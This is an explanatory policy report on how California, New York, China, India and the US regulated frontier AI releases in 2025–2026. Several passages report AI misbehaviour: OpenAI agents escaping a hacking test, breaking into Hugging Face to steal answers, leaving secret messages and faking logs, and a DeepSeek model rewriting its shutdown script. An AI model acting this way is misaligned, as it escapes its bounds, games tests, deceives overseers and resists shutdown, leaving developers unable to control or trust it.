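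Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will examine any model that might help build a biological weapon. SB 53 does not require that examination, but once the company has published the promise, releasing such a model without the examination breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a fine. Falsely claiming that the experts examined the model is another violation. To drop the promise legally, the company has to change its framework and publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

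The weakness of SB 53 is that companies can lower their risk of breaking their promises by making fewer or vaguer ones. The fines are also small for the companies that face them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of turnover. Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but do not face its fines.

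Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This makes the law's whistleblower protections especially important, but late amendments narrowed them, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

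### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards its framework required at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

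OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitute tests, having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

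Under SB 53, a court could decide what OpenAI's framework meant, whereas before the law this would have been an argument about whether the company had kept its word. But OpenAI wrote the framework and ran the tests whose results determine whether its interpretation matters. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had apparently brought no case over the release.

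Evidence about other companies is limited. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. But at a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will omit companies' names.

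### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

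Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law may not have applied. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which happened here. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all, especially the catastrophic risk condition.

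The evidence of deception grew stronger after Arnold and Llerena wrote and the official testified. A late-August report by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the condition about catastrophic risk remained, and a company can hardly judge whether it is met until someone has investigated the incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that this order is wrong, because a report is meant to start that investigation.

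Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and it did not require deception or injury. But the incident had to have demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that it had nothing to report. The bill's yearly audits might have mattered more. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate but limited the period they could examine to 18 days, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

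OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He sued on November 16, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

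SB 53 was written to punish conduct such as developers breaking their own policies and misleading the public, but the complaint's title page instead cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a part, because unfair-competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. Even so, the state's largest action against an AI developer relies at least partly on laws that would have been available without SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so even in a formal investigation, investigators have struggled to get details that better incident reports might have provided.

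### Open-weight models under SB 53

SB 53 applies to open-weight developers because it defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes posting its weights. A large developer must publish the same framework and risk summaries whether it offers the model as a service or as a download. The law does not require the developer to control copies after release or to be able to shut them down, so the main objections to SB 1047 do not apply to SB 53.

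The compute threshold leaves out many open-weight models, including smaller ones from companies that are otherwise covered. A foreign developer with less than $500 million in revenue would not have to publish a framework or risk summaries. It would still have to publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it would face no fine for failing to do either. Apparently no public account exists of what open-weight developers have filed, and the summaries of internal risks are confidential. Even if a developer complied fully, the public would learn only how it judged the risk of releasing its weights.

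### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Arnold and Llerena note that the RAISE Act, SB 53 and a similar Illinois law all define a reportable incident identically, so a faster deadline would not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress overrides state laws first.

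## China and India: approval before a public launch

Developers in California and the EU can release a model without government approval. In China, a company usually needs that approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, and 1,245 services had received it by the end of October 2026. India told companies in March 2024 to get permission before offering untested models, but dropped the requirement two weeks later.

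### What triggers approval in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and several other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect that August. According to Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Research and in-house use are exempt as long as the public in China has no access.

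In China, a public service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity," roughly the power to influence what people think or to bring them together to act. An earlier draft would have required an assessment for every public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower wording seems to have made little difference. Lawyers and industry insiders say regulators have applied it to all ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

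That account comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The measures refer to an older registry for recommendation algorithms rather than creating a new license. Companies file with that registry within 10 working days after launching a service. But regulators built a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI, and one of the lawyers said the practice had started before the law.

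Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan considers the procedure closer to licensing, because regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise's findings support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. Officials get access to these services before launch and can keep them offline, so the filing is in effect a release license.

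### How a company gets approved

The procedure changes often and differs between provinces, but in 2024 it went roughly as follows:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its model and submits a self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the CAC's provincial office accounts for trying out the model before launch.
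4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it, and the central office adds it to a national list.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices question the models, while others said these offices only forward documents to the central CAC. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies.

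An app that calls an already approved model through a programming interface follows a simpler process. The developer registers the app with the local office and must show users which model it runs on and the model's filing number.

Reliable figures on how long approval takes are scarce. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* quotes an anonymous employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said the company failed its first audit for unclear reasons and passed the second, and that the process took months. Companies cannot formally fail the approval process, because they can always revise the model and resubmit it. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up or are still waiting.

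### Approval in large numbers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 filings by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 that year. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filings and 955 local app registrations as of October 31, 2026. Filings therefore rose from an average of about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Some filings cover foreign companies' products. A headline from the business news outlet Yicai, published alongside *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reports that Apple Intelligence had completed filing for tablets and laptops.

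In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the thorough procedure to high-risk models. That August, the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

Requiring approval also does not ensure compliance. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first stage of a CAC enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over six times the number of filings and registrations combined. Some of those products may have broken rules other than the approval requirement, but the CAC still has to enforce the rules as well as process applications.

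### What the tests measure

Companies use a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654, to prepare for approval. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in training data and AI-generated content, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Companies test for these risks with three sets of questions.

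| What the company tests | Minimum number of questions written | Minimum random sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% are |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 objectionable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive would fail, because the questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs."

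The standard is formally voluntary, and companies run these tests themselves or hire a firm of their choice. This resembles attestation, with the officials' own questioning as the outside check. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites the technology company NetEase as saying that provincial offices often ask for better scores than the standard specifies. NetEase recommended that companies write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and that their models refuse at least 97% of those they should refuse. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has some interest in making approval sound difficult.

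Eight of the 31 risks come under the heading of socialist core values. They include subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine more concern discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each core-values or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. That comes to 400 questions on core values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

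By that count, politics does not dominate the tests. It gets more weight in the list of blocked keywords, which must have at least 200 entries for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk, with no minimum for the other risks. Officials may also concentrate on politics in their own tests. They do not publish their questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be the priority.

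None of the 31 risks specifically concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control over an AI system. Instructions for a bomb might count as promoting terrorism, but the standard does not require companies to test whether a model will give them. A technical document from February 2024 told developers to watch for deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but gave no details on how. Bit Wise found that the drafters of the national standard removed this passage. The question sets also measure only how a model responds to direct questions, not what it could do after a user had removed its refusals.

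China's record shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before they launch, but not that it could test that many for dangerous capabilities. Asking a chatbot 1,000 questions about forbidden subjects is far easier than finding out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Whether posting weights needs approval

The interim measures regulate services, and a file of weights is not obviously a service. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer generation services, including through programming interfaces "or other means." People who download weights run the model themselves, so the company that posted the weights does not generate anything for them. Uploading weights therefore probably does not require a filing, although regulators could argue that "other means" covers it. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to both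 open and closed models. This is consistent with that reading, because an open-weight model needs a filing once somebody offers it to the Chinese public as a service.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot therefore need approval for their public chatbots and programming interfaces in China, but apparently not for releasing model weights to download. Another company that hosts DeepSeek's weights for the Chinese public would have to make its own filing, according to AppInChina's business guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. The CAC can enforce these rules inside China by suspending a service or having a foreign one blocked, but the rules don't control copies running in other countries.

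Approval can still influence the weights. If a developer trains its model to pass the tests and then publishes that version, the weights retain the effects of that training but don't include the keyword filters on the company's servers. The standard requires models that run on a phone or similar device to check answers against a keyword list, keep logs and receive updates. A phone maker can meet these requirements because it controls the software around the model, but someone who downloads only the weights can leave all of these measures out.

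Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases spread Chinese technology abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely, but thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

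### Export controls that cover weights

Two months later, the government proposed a rule that does apply to open-weight releases. On October 16, 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Until the revised list takes effect, companies have to register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad. On the registration form, they mainly have to give the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

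Under the proposal, a model would count as large if it used more than 10²⁶ training operations, had more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranked among the world's ten most capable. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) takes these figures from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Models trained on what China classifies as "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size, and companies could not export models trained on "core data".

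A ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. But companies that open-source a restricted technology would get a license almost automatically, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The table compares these controls with the CAC's system.

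| What a Chinese company does | CAC approval | Proposed export license |
|---|---|---|
| Offers its own chatbot to the public in China | Filing | None |
| Offers an app in China that calls an approved model | Local registration | None |
| Hosts another developer's open weights for the public in China | Filing | None |
| Serves users abroad through an app or programming interface | None | None |
| Posts the weights of a restricted model | Apparently none | Nearly automatic |
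| Installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | None | Required |

A license that officials grant almost automatically works much like registration, but it would let them legally refuse a later release. The state-affiliated account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to open-source their models, though neither company immediately commented. Public consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries had apparently not adopted the revised list by early December.

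For now, China's closest equivalent to a safety test for open weights is a company's own policy. On December 3, DeepSeek announced that it would decide separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to release its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will assess marginal risk by comparing each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. About a week earlier, the safety organization Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. People who download the weights get the model without those filters, so approval of the hosted service would be a poor guide to whether the downloaded model is safe.

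### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models available to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done. The advisory came shortly after a public row over how Google's Gemini chatbot answered when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, so political content was a concern in India too.

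The advisory did not define "unreliable," describe any test or explain how to apply for permission. The ministry cited platforms' duties under India's Information Technology Act and warned of penalties, but neither the act nor the rules under it created a permission system for AI models. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, acknowledged that the advisory was not legally binding and called it a signal of future regulation.

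Technology founders and investors objected that the advisory would hold back small companies, and Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. On March 4, Chandrasekhar said that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to startups, but the text contained no such exemption. The wording could also have covered model weights that a foreign developer posted for anyone to download, and the advisory contained no instructions for how such a developer would ask for permission.

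The ministry issued a replacement on March 15 that dropped the need for permission and the 15-day report. The ministry still asked platforms to label undertested or unreliable models and to warn users, for example with a pop-up, that the output might be wrong.

China's 2023 measures were vague as well, but the CAC already had an algorithm registry and provincial offices, and it soon developed tests. India's ministry had announced no equivalent. Since every language model makes mistakes, the ministry would have had to decide how reliable a model needed to be before ruling on any application.

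## The United States in 2026: voluntary review and export licenses

No US law requires a company to get approval before it launches an AI model. But in June 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to shut off two models for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of another. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order in which President Trump offered developers a voluntary review and said he was not imposing a licensing requirement.

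### The offer of voluntary review

Officials were already testing some models under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and officials would select together.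 The public release would follow. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order without a new law or an existing statute to rely on.

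The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three gaps in a voluntary review: major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that declined might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

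### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

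The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* that the letter threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A developer that had verified its customers' identities might have kept serving Americans.

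The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, which officials feared would help people carry out cyberattacks. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, gives both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls as a last resort after it refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

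Anthropic later tested that claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, Fable's marginal risk was small, and shutting it off protected very little. But Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can do little to check this because, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out the executive order.

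### How export law reached a chatbot

An export license, unlike a release license, covers only sending a controlled item abroad or sharing it with a foreign person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and detailed regulations.

Normally, BIS publishes a list of the items that need a license. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

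According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an awkward basis for a rule that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the act requires for emerging technologies, and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

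The controls reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule clearly covers an engineer who hands over secret blueprints, but whether it covers a chatbot is much less certain, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the model.

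Rozenshtein considered three things the department might have been trying to control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the same possibilities after Bloomberg published the letter.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Rozenshtein | Harvard Law Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | The best fit with the law, but ordinary users never receive the weights | Access to the weights is probably a release of technology |
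| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably covered, if the answers help people develop or use controlled items | The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Far from clear that this is an export | Probably not a release, because users never see the weights or code |

Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. They differ largely because Rozenshtein wrote before the letter's text was public, when the letter might still have been based on the weights or on specific answers. Both analyses doubt the broadest theory, which the department needed to cut off every foreign user.

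The department's best reply is that giving foreigners access to a model arguably hands over the technology if they can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. By analogy, access to a model should not count as an export just because someone could extract its abilities through a slow and difficult process.

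BIS's past advice also weakens the department's case. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend those controls to foreigners' remote access. The bill suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

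Controls on the weights themselves would have had a stronger legal basis. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. As a result, the department had no published standard for AI models to apply to Anthropic a year later.

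Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether using a chatbot is an export.

### The terms of Fable's return

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. He cited "significant progress" in their talks but reserved the right to change the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable remained unavailable. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

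Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

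Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but rejected more of programmers' harmless requests.

These terms gave the government a say over models Anthropic had not yet built. Unlike the pledges companies made to the White House in 2023, they also came with a penalty, since the department had just shown that it could shut off a product within hours. But they were a private settlement with one company, and did not specify what would lead to a similar letter to another developer or how that developer could get it lifted. The four House members had asked Lutnick to explain both.

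### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to release the model to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Around 20 partners got access on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer."

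OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* it complained that such a process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI accepted the delay because it saw this as the quickest route to a wider launch.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public launch, which took place on July 9. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). The government's request had delayed general access by 13 days, less than the 30 days the executive order allowed for review.

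### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House denied that it had approved GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order says only that the relevant section does not authorize it. The department still imposed a license requirement on Anthropic 10 days after the order.

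Critics on the left and right have called the government's approach "de facto licensing." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat behind every later request. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted that the system would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone, and used export law because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model off. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

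Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It argued that if one narrow flaw in a model's safeguards were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. After the controls ended, it called for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

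The export controls did not amount to a general release license. Anthropic launched Fable without asking permission, and Lutnick's letter applied to only two models. In practice, the government used a power to block models, first against one already in use and then, by request, against one about to launch. It did so without the usual limits on such a power. The European Commission, for instance, needs evidence from an evaluation before it can make a company reduce a systemic risk, while Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

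A blocking power can still lead companies to behave as if they needed a license. If a company could lose its newest product overnight for refusing a request, it is safer to wait until officials are satisfied, and OpenAI did wait. However, this is only one case. OpenAI was already discussing the new review process with the administration, so it might have agreed to a short delay even without the example of Anthropic.

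It is also unclear whether the government treated the two companies fairly. In February, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company was challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the request to OpenAI two weeks later shows that officials' concerns were not limited to Anthropic. If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic received an order because it had turned down a request. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether security or hostility to the company mattered more.

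In August, five Democratic senators said they supported action against serious security risks but warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Some European lawmakers similarly called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Neither group offered figures on how many customers had switched.

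### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary review framework on time. Officials went over it with selected companies the next day but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

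Axios reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would review the model for up to 30 days. During that time, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

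The limit on employees' access is unusual, because most rules on release let a company use an unreleased model internally. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and misses anything that goes wrong earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while the company was still testing them, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

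Sources told the Daily Signal that the secrecy protected national security and that the framework was still changing (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but saw none for hiding how the program works. His distinction is sensible because publishing the test could help a company train its model to pass, whereas publishing the definitions and deadlines would mainly tell developers whether the framework applied to them. Secrecy also favors the companies that officials briefed. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

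The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. This had apparently not changed by early December. There also appears to be no public list of the models companies have submitted, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers use the framework or whether a review has changed a release. The pledge that six companies signed at the White House in September is separate and relies on private auditors.

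Political pressure on the arrangement is growing. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more congressional oversight and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Several bills on frontier models are also pending in Congress, including the MONITOR Act.

### Leaving out open models

The framework excludes open models and states that it should not be read as restricting them after release. The White House has not publicly explained why. Mitchell reports that officials told the industry they might add open-weight models later.

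One possible reason is that the framework provides for a gradual release, from the government to trusted partners and then to the public, and a developer can control each step only while it holds the weights. But an open-weight developer also holds the weights until it uploads them, so it could give officials 30 days with the model as easily as OpenAI could. The reason would therefore justify different rules after release, but not an exemption from review.

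Competition is another possible reason for the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the briefing. Mitchell mentions the meeting but does not report that Huang asked for an exemption.

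The main objection to the exemption is that it leaves out the models for which early review matters most, since developers can't shut off published weights as Anthropic shut off Fable. Some of the models that most worry Washington are also open, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But adding open models to a voluntary American framework would mostly affect American developers such as Nvidia and Meta, because the Chinese companies would probably not join.

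Some open-weight developers dislike the exemption too. Nolan reports that they do not know whether they may submit a model for review, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A hospital or bank choosing between two similar models could well pick the one with a federal review, even if the review covered only hacking.

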